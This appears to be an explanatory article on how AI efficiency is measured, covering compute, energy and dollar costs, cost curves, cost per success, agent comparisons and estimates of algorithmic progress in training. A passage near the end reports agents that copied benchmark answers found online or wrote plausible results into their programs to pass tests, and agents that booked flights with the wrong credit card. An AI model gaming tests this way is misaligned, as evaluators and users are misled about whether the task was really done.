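# Measuring efficiency in AI: reaching the same result with fewer resources

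## What does it mean to reach the same result with fewer resources?

Efficiency in artificial intelligence is the relation between what a system achieves and the resources it uses, such as computation, energy, time, data or money. One system is more efficient than another if it reaches the same result with fewer resources. Efficiency matters to the companies that pay for the machines and to anyone worried about their electricity use. It also matters to forecasters, because a laboratory that halves the computation it needs can do about as much as one that buys twice the hardware. Some researchers also include efficiency in their definition of intelligence.

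Efficiency is harder to measure than its definition suggests. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published estimates of the energy used for similar AI tasks differ by a factor of ten because researchers have not agreed on what to include.

### Some vocabulary

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Training takes a lot of computation up front, while inference takes little per answer but continues for as long as people use the model. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites 2019 estimates by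 the chip maker NVIDIA and by Amazon that inference accounts for 80–90% of all machine-learning work in the cloud.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token takes computation, so a model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers uses more computation than a model of the same size that answers immediately.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, means such operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns readers not to confuse the two.

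An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools or acting on an environment. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The model itself only turns input into output, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to feed it information, store its notes and carry out its actions. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can cost quite different amounts to run, because the harness determines how much text the model has to process at each step.

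### Result, resource, boundary

An efficiency claim has a fixed result, a resource to measure, and a boundary that determines which uses of that resource count. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to the same accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The fixed result was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. This matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The resource was computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The boundary included each network's final training run but excluded the computation its designers used to develop it.

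Changing any of the three changes the measured gain. AlexNet needed 90 passes through its training data to reach 79.1% accuracy, but after 62 passes it had already reached 78.8%, just 0.3 percentage points lower. Hernandez and Brown noted that if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44.

Machine learning results are nearly always scores, whereas a list is either sorted or not. A method that reaches one score with few resources may be the wrong method for reaching a slightly higher one. Dehghani and colleagues point to an image network that researchers trained on a short schedule and a long one. Accuracy rose much faster on the short schedule but levelled off at a lower value. So even if method A reaches some quality twice as fast as method B, B may be the first to reach a slightly higher quality, and A may never reach it.

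Measuring a different resource can reverse a ranking of models by efficiency. Dehghani and colleagues compared variants of the transformer, the standard design for language models. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters at every layer, so it does well on parameter count but poorly on FLOP, since reusing a parameter does not save any arithmetic. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so it does poorly on parameter count but well on FLOP and speed. Time is also ambiguous. A machine that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second, but a user waiting for a single answer still waits the full second.

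Data and memory are resources too. *Efficient AI*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a photo search app for a phone. The model has to fit in the phone's memory, run without draining the battery, and learn from one person's pictures, whereas a larger system would have millions. A developer can improve any one of these at the expense of the others.

The boundary, meaning which resources are counted, is the part of an efficiency claim that people most often leave unstated. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the energy used by a median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant. On a narrow boundary, close to the usual practice of counting only the active AI chips, the prompt used 0.10 watt-hours. The figure rose to 0.24 watt-hours when they added the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for jumps in demand, and the data centre's cooling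 and power conversion. Even this wider count omits training, networks outside the data centre, the user's device and the energy used to make the chips, although their separate figure for carbon emissions does include chip manufacture. These are Google's own figures about its own product, but Google does state what they cover. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what he had included. Elsworth and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody can compare his number with any other.

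### Where the cost can fall

Once the result, the resource and the boundary are defined, a drop in use of the resource can come from the algorithm (fewer operations), the software (less of the machine standing idle), or the substrate, the physical system that carries out the computation (less energy or money per operation).

Sorting illustrates the role of the algorithm. A simple way to sort a list of n items is to search the list for the smallest item, set it aside, search the rest for the next smallest, and so on. For a million items in random order, the first pass takes 999,999 comparisons and the second takes 999,998. The total is n(n − 1)/2, or about 5×10¹¹, the same as comparing every pair of items once.

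Merge sort gets the same result by treating the list as a million sorted lists of one item each, merging neighbours into sorted pairs, merging the pairs into fours, and so on until one list remains. Merging two sorted lists only requires comparing the items at the front, so each round takes at most a million comparisons. The sorted stretches double in length each round, so twenty rounds are enough, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The total is about n log₂ n, or 2×10⁷ comparisons, which is a saving of roughly 25,000 times.

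Faster hardware also saves time. On a machine that makes a billion comparisons per second, the simple method takes about 500 seconds and merge sort about 0.02. A chip ten times faster cuts these to 50 seconds and 0.002. The savings from the algorithm and the chip multiply, so merge sort on the new chip is 250,000 times faster than the simple method on the old one. Hernandez and Brown observed that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply in the same way in AI.

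The chip's factor of ten is the same for every list, but the factor from merge sort depends on the list's length. Merge sort is about 50 times faster for a thousand items but offers almost no saving for ten, where the simpler methods are usually faster in practice. In its usual form, it also needs spare memory as large as the list, so it may not be a saving for somebody short of memory.

Software sits between the algorithm and the chip, and programmers can make it run far faster or slower without changing either. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at MIT, multiplied two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, which takes 2³⁷ operations, or about 137 billion. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, and used less than 0.001% of the machine's peak speed. Rewriting it in C, which a compiler translates directly into machine instructions,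 made it 18 times faster. Reordering the three nested loops made it another 6.5 times faster, because the processor could then read numbers that lay side by side in memory. Leiserson then used all 18 processor cores instead of one, cut the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in fast memory, and used special instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took 0.39 seconds, 53,292 times faster than the Python version on the same machine and with the same number of operations. Leiserson warned his students that they would not generally see gains of this size. These gains are also limited by the machine's peak speed. The final version ran at about 42% of that peak, so it could be made at most about 2.4 times faster in this way.

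A single line of arithmetic ties the layers together:

running time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the program achieves. *The Framework Tax* (2023) describes this ratio as a common way to report how well software uses a device. The algorithm determines the number of operations, the software determines most of the utilisation, and the substrate determines the peak speed. Multiplying the time by the machine's hourly price gives the cost, and multiplying the time by its power draw gives the energy.

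Improving one layer in the formula often disturbs the others. Designers of "sparse" networks, in which many of the parameters are zero or unused for a given input, have cut the theoretical operation count by orders of magnitude, but Dehghani and colleagues report that the speed-ups are much smaller. Fetching scattered numbers from memory takes far longer on current chips than doing the arithmetic, so utilisation falls as the operation count falls. *The Framework Tax* holds, for similar reasons, that FLOP counts often fail to predict real running time.

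A price in dollars combines all the layers with market pricing. In DawnBench, a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply, entrants cut the price of reaching a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold saving in FLOP for the same accuracy. The two figures cover different periods, so their ratio means little, but better chips, fuller use of them, and cheaper cloud computing could explain the larger drop in price. The dollar figure is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know what a classifier costs, but not for someone who wants to know whether researchers have learned to train classifiers better.

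For decades few programmers had much reason to distinguish between the layers. According to Leiserson, as reported by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020), chips improved so quickly that programmers could put ease of writing ahead of speed and rely on the next chip to run slow code faster. As transistors near the limits of how small they can get, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, expect further gains to come from software, algorithms and hardware design, and to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

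### Whose efficiency?

People who speak of an efficient AI may mean how few resources the system needs to run, how good it is at finding less resource-intensive methods for other tasks, or how far a whole field has reduced the resources needed for the same result over the years.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a company's programs still sort by comparing every pair, and it hires an agent that spends $1,000 on tokens and comes back with merge sort. The agent is a very expensive way to sort a list, but it has done well at finding a cheaper method. If each sort now saves the company one cent, the search pays for itself after 100,000 sorts. (A tester would also want to know whether the agent worked the method out or remembered it from a textbook.) The merge sort program, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run but will never improve anything else.

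EfficientNet, the network that needed the least training compute in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, owed much of its performance to architecture search, according to its designers. In architecture search, a program automatically tries out many network designs. EfficientNet's 44-fold saving counts only the final training run, not the search. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, acknowledged in its summary of their study that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the total used in development. Whether the search was worth the compute depends on how many people go on to train or run the network it found.

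Progress in efficiency is a property of the whole field, not of any one system, and it can occur while researchers use more computation. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 25, while the computation used in the largest training runs, which pursued new results, grew by a factor of 300,000.

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress rather than observe it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the common practice of taking the growth in what AI systems can do, subtracting the part explained by growth in training computation, and crediting the rest to better algorithms. This produces a single number for all developers, but the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the scale at which it is used. Merge sort, for example, improves efficiency by a factor of 50 for a thousand items and 25,000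 for a million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a similar pattern in language models. Better algorithms made developers who kept scaling up along the frontier of computation tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

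## How is the cost of a fixed result measured?

An AI system's score usually depends on how much the tester spends on the attempt. With a larger budget, the system can reason for longer, check its work or try again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. Its accuracy was close to 0% with a single try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. To find the cost of a given result, a tester therefore needs to know how the score changes across the whole range of spending.

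The cost curve, s(x), gives the score s reached by spending x, which can be in dollars, tokens or seconds. The score can be the share of tasks solved on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the chance of solving a single task, or a quantity such as how much faster a program runs.

There are two basic ways to read the curve. A fixed-budget measure sets the spending b in advance and reports the score s(b). Most published test results are fixed-budget measures. A fixed-target measure sets the score q in advance and reports s⁻¹(q), the least spending at which the system reaches q. If the system never reaches q, the cost is infinite.

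Suppose system A scores 40% for $1 and gains 10 percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold, while system B scores 20% for $1 but gains 20 points. Their curves cross at $100, where both score 60%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for $10 | 50% | 40% |
| Score for $1,000 | 70% | 80% |
| Cost of reaching 50% | $10 | $32 |
| Cost of reaching 70% | $1,000 | $316 |

Which system is more efficient depends on the target. A needs about a third of the resources B does to reach 50%, but the ratio is reversed for a target of 70%.

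The slope of the curve, or the returns to spending, is a useful third number. It is 10 points per tenfold increase in spending for A and 20 for B. If the score has no upper limit, as with the speed of a program, testers often use the elasticity instead, which is the percentage rise in the score for a 1% rise in spending. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the budget multiplies the score by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

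Testers can also compare the system with people by dividing the cost of human experts by the cost of the AI system at a fixed score. This ratio is called the human-relative cost. If experts need $20 to reach 50% and $3,000 to reach 70%, system B costs more than the experts at 50% (a ratio of 0.63) but less than a ninth as much at 70%. The ratio is the same at every target only if one curve is a copy of the other, stretched along the cost axis. A related measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people catch up with the agent.

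An agent that knows it has $10 may work differently from one that a tester stops after the first $10 of a $1,000 attempt, so drawing the curve from points along one long run can understate what the agent would do with a small budget. The curve should also count the cost of everything the attempt uses, including running experiments.

### What a small budget hides

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured cost curves in tokens on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks with the same simple harness. For the other two, which covered hacking, they reused earlier data from an overlapping set of models.

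In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

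The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with a larger one. The last column shows the average gain divided by the size of the budget increase, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
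| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, a test at the usual budget clearly understates what the models can do. TerminalBench scores may have more room to rise than they appear to, because the larger budget was only 1.4 times the usual one and all six models were still improving at the limit. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking puzzles were also still improving at the limit. Longer runs barely helped on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the test had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

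McFadyen and colleagues then separated three possible reasons why newer models do better. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach. Token efficiency is how few tokens it uses to do so. They compared models on the five main benchmarks and the hacking puzzles. Reach improved on all six, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Token use fell on four and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

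Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens and so hide a real saving. The authors repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve and found much the same pattern. Progress between these generations therefore consisted mostly of getting results that older models could not get, or could not get reliably. A fixed-target measure captures such progress poorly, because the cost of a newly solved task falls from infinity to a finite number, and that saving can't be expressed as a ratio.

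The study also contains real examples of crossing curves, which come from comparing one long run with ten short runs that use the same total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted the ten runs as a success if any of them produced a right answer. Ten short runs did better on HealthBench once the total passed roughly 23,000 tokens, and on Humanity's Last Exam from about 219,000. On FrontierMath, one long run stayed ahead until the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens, and three of the newest models still did worse with ten short runs at the limit.

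These scores are based on each run's best answer, even if the model had no way to identify which answer that was. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Cost per success

For tasks that a system either solves or fails, a single number can combine the price of an attempt with its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this number as the expected spending needed to get one correct answer.

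Let C be the average cost of an attempt and R its chance of success. The user always pays for a first attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails, and the user is back at the start. The expected number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R. The expected cost is

cost per success = C ÷ R

A system that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $0.50 per success. One that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs about $0.42 per success. The second system costs four times as much per attempt but about 16% less per success.

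The formula assumes that each retry is independent of the last, but a model that fails because it lacks some fact will probably fail again. Suppose a model always solves a fifth of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, and the formula gives an average cost per success of $0.50. That figure is wrong for both groups of problems, since the actual cost is $0.10 on those the model can solve and infinite on the others.

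Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately. Where no model succeeds, or where a person would be cheaper, they use the estimated cost of hiring an expert. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 cost $2.85 per problem compared with $15.33 for the small model, both with expert help.

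Much of that cost is the expert's pay. For o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, the cost was $2.03 per AIME problem. Using Indian rates of pay for the expert lowered it to $0.49, with no change to the model.

The other assumption is that the user can recognise a correct answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so its cost per success is only four times the cost of a guess. Erol and colleagues tried random guessing with Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Guessing cost $0.00021 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with expert help. The guesser is useless, because nobody could pick out its correct answers without already knowing them.

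If checking an answer costs V, the formula becomes (C + V) ÷ R. With a check that costs $0.20, the two systems in the earlier example cost $1.50 and $0.63 per success, so the gap between them grows from 16% to a factor of more than two. Cheap, unreliable systems look best when checking is free, as when a computer can test each answer. Erol and colleagues left checking costs out of their main results but describe how to add them.

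Cost per success is also only an average. With the $0.10 system, about one user in nine would still have no correct answer after ten attempts.

### Comparing agents at equal cost

Retrying raises scores so easily that it can make other methods look better than they are. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems. Researchers had proposed several elaborate agents for these problems, which examined their own failed programs, reflected on the errors or explored alternative solutions. Each problem came with example tests, so an agent could check a program before submitting it.

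The authors compared three such agents with simple alternatives. One ran the model up to five times, stopping once its program passed the example tests. A second, warming, did the same but raised the randomness of the model's output with each try. A third, escalation, started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Of the three elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The earlier papers had not compared their agents with these alternatives, so they lacked good evidence that reflection or debugging had produced the gains. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that tests of agents must control for cost even when money doesn't matter, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect more attempts. They acknowledge that the elaborate methods may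 still help on harder problems.

The cost of an agent also depends on how often people use it. In a second experiment, Kapoor and colleagues paid once to search for shorter prompts that preserved a question-answering agent's accuracy. This cut the cost of each later use by 53% with one model and 41% with another. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

The measured cost also depends on how a test presents its tasks. In NovelQA, a model gets all the questions about a novel together, so it has to read the book only once. A system that looks up relevant passages then costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. Real readers ask questions one at a time, and in that case looking up passages costs over 20 times less, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would greatly underestimate the saving.

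### Disagreement between units

Parameter count and FLOP can rank the same systems differently, sometimes by a wide margin, as the Universal Transformer and the Switch Transformer illustrate. In another example from Dehghani and colleagues, widening an image classifier's patches from 8 pixels to 64 raised its parameter count from 86.5 million to 95.3 million, but cut its FLOP by a factor of about 84 and its time per image by a factor of about 65.

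Comparing models by FLOP and by seconds can give different results when some steps have to wait for others. Dehghani and colleagues compared a network with many layers to one with fewer, wider layers. The two needed similar amounts of arithmetic, so the deeper network's accuracy made it the better choice on that measure. But a chip can do the work within a wide layer all at once, while each layer has to wait for the one before it, so the deeper network no longer had a clear advantage when measured in seconds.

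Methods can also rank differently on cost than on speed. Asking a model the same question three times and taking the majority answer costs three times as much as asking once, but takes about as long if the calls run side by side. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six benchmarks, but they note that it could look very effective if time mattered rather than money. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), an OpenAI research agent based on o4-mini is among the best choices for its cost but not for its speed, and the reverse is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is only suggestive, because the conditions behind the two lists may differ.

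A faster chip can use more energy than a slower one if it draws more power. For example, a chip that is twice as fast but draws three times the power uses 50% more energy for the same task, so comparisons of chips need a measure such as accuracy per watt.

Token counts are convenient because they don't change when a company changes its prices, but a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) recorded both tokens and dollars for about 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Judged by token use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices on three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but judged by dollar cost, it was among the best on only one. Its output tokens were expensive, at $75 per million, compared with $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices also change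 quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

Which unit to use depends on the question. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers who want to know whether a design is better should avoid dollars, since prices change and large companies can offer discounts. Someone choosing a model for a product needs dollar costs, and indirect measures of cost can mislead. Mistral advertised its models with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token, where Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B. One cloud provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts along with dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

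### A set of best choices or a single index

With two or more measures, there may be no single best system. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer who cares only about those measures can ignore all other systems.

Keeping only the models on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost often removes most of the candidates. On the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, fewer than a third of the models were on that frontier for a typical benchmark. The most expensive model to run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks.

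Considering mixtures of agents can rule out a few more agents. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 80% at $3. Sending half the tasks to each solves 60% at an average of $2. A third agent that solves 55% at $2 is then a poor choice, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more successful than it.

The frontier does not tell the buyer which of the remaining systems to choose, and some researchers would like one number that does. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, proposes the index

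I = C^α · P^β ÷ [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

C is larger when the system has a shorter description, counting both the model and the errors it leaves (this C is not the cost of an attempt). P is larger when the system's predictions are better. T is the amount of a resource the system uses, and T₀ is a reference amount. The exponents α, β and γ are positive weights that the user chooses.

Jiang derives the formula from axioms. One is that the burdens of successive proportional increases in resource use should add up to the total burden, which leads to the logarithm. Another is that doubling one quantity should multiply the index by the same factor, whatever the other quantities are. Anyone who thinks wasted energy matters more in a system that predicts badly has reason to reject this axiom.

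The weights are the larger difficulty because changing them can change the ranking. Jiang gives three systems with (C, P, T) equal to (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and sets T₀ to 1. With all weights at 1, the first two systems tie at 2.36 and the third scores 1.53. If α rises to 2, the first system scores 9.45, the third about 3.07 and the second 2.36. If β rises to 2 instead, the first and second systems swap places. Changing T₀ can also alter the order.

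Jiang proves that a system which dominates another gets a higher index whatever the weights. The weights therefore matter only in choosing between systems on the frontier, which is the choice the index is meant to settle. The formula makes the user's preferences explicit and consistent, but the user still has to decide what they are. Jiang calls the index a constructed measure, not a definition of intelligence, and says that users should apply firm limits on safety or speed before calculating it.

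Cost per success is also an index, with a weight of one on each of its two parts. Its weights are less arbitrary because they follow from a procedure people use, which is to retry until the answer is right. This justification doesn't apply when retrying is impossible. If a correct answer is worth $10 and there is time for only one attempt, the $0.10 system in the earlier example is worth an average of $1.90 after its cost, and the $0.40 system is worth $9.10.

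### When do two results count as the same?

A claim of equal results at lower cost needs a standard for what counts as equal, and that standard must first account for chance. On one benchmark of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. With 100 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a three-point gap could easily be luck, though it could also be real. To claim that the results are the same, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then run enough tasks to rule out a difference that large.

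Many agent tests are too expensive to run repeatedly. Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one agent once on SWE-bench, a set of over 2,000 software tasks, could cost more than $8,000. They also found that few developers report error margins, and that many published scores were higher than the best score they got in five attempts to reproduce them.

The flatter the cost curve, the more an error in the score changes the estimated cost. If a score is uncertain by e points and the curve gains g points per tenfold increase in spending, the cost of reaching a target is uncertain by a factor of 10^(e/g). For system A at the start of this section, which gains 10 points, an error of three points changes the estimated cost by a factor of two. For system B, which gains 20, the factor is 1.4. Fixed-target costs are therefore least reliable near a plateau, where even a small improvement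 is expensive.

Two systems with the same average score can also differ in reliability. One may solve the same half of the tasks every time, while the other solves each task half the time. The second is better for someone who can check results and retry, but someone who needs to know in advance which tasks are safe to hand over is better off with the first. Small differences in reliability grow when a job has many steps. If a job has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%.

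The score may leave out something that matters to the user. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of many runs for unwanted behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card details both score zero on a benchmark, although the leak could cost far more than the whole test.

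Successful runs also differ in how the agent passed. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and several others wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Copying an answer often uses fewer tokens than working it out, so comparing token use at equal scores can favour an agent that has not done the task.

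## How much of the saving in training comes from better algorithms?

Researchers express a saving in training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed to match an older one. If the old method takes 3×10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one takes 10²⁰, the gain is 3. A "method" includes the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and how computation is split between model size and the amount of training text. Some researchers also include the choice of text, which is one reason their estimates differ.

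### From single targets to fitted curves

The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers came in several steps. OpenAI lists a network that matched AlexNet with 4.3 times less computation in 2014, two more that did so with 11 and 21 times less in 2017, and EfficientNet in 2019. On average, the computation needed halved about every 15 months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Some other tasks showed faster gains over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the original Transformer of 2017 beat a 2014 system with 61 times less computation. OpenAI warned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks.

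The rate also depends on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated halving times for several levels of accuracy on images. For networks whose first guess is right 60% of the time, close to AlexNet's level, the halving time was 7.7 months. At 84% it was 5.4 months, and at 88% it was 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Only the best recent networks came near 88%, so the last figure is based on a short period.

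In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, taken mostly from published papers. Each result was a model's loss on a standard collection of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

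They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

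Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the date of publication, so a billion parameters in 2023 count for more than a billion in 2012. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the pair of growth rates that best fits the data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so gains in the two amounts multiply. For instance, if effective model size doubled every 20 months and effective data every 14, effective computation would double about every 8 months (1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/14)).

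The central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over roughly a decade, this compounds to a reduction of about 22,000 times. Growth in the computation used for training contributed even more to the improvement in language models. The estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason at length.

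The preferred formula assumes that a year's progress in algorithms cuts the compute needed for training by the same factor for large and small models. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of the formula. Those in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred formula, so the published data could not establish whether the factor is the same at every scale.

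### Testing changes one at a time

A fitted curve gives the total saving but does not identify the inventions behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to identify those inventions. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

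| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Gives the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers within a layer | 1.17 |
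| Different learning-rate schedules | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | under 1.05 |

No single change in the table doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying those gains, including the earlier switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7 times. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern model with the LSTM, they measured 7.9 times. They suggest that an older part may work worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for, so replacing parts one at a time would exaggerate the contribution of each.

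The size of this shortfall is uncertain. For four changes made after 2017, multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, but the joint gain was 1.33. These joint figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs instead give a joint gain of 2.7 for the four changes, which is much closer to 3.55, and 5.9 for the whole move from the LSTM.

Some inventions were too hard to test in such small models, so the researchers relied on other people's estimates. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better training text and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

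### Why a gain can grow with scale

The missing factor could come from methods that save more when developers use more computation. Suppose the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the irreducible loss, falls as a power of the computation C, with the old method's equal to aC^−α and the new method's equal to bC^−β.

Now let the old method use an amount C, and let C′ be the amount with which the new method reaches the same loss. Then

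b(C′)^−β = aC^−α

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C ÷ C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls more steeply and the gain keeps growing. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the power is 1 − 5/6, or 1/6, so even with both methods unchanged, a million times more computation makes the gain ten times larger.

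The formula also implies that a method with a steeper curve can perform worse than the old one in small experiments. Below some value of C the gain is less than 1, so a researcher who tests only small models would reject the method. Limited computation can therefore delay the discovery of better algorithms as well as reduce the gains from them.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory of what came before, while a Transformer can directly use all the earlier tokens in its window. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the amount of computation developers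 used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

A Transformer with the four later changes reversed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent made little difference to the exponent either. In these experiments, most of the steepening came from the Transformer itself. This agrees with earlier evidence from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which credits the Transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale and multi-query attention, a later refinement, with no gain in training.

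### Reconstructing the historical gain

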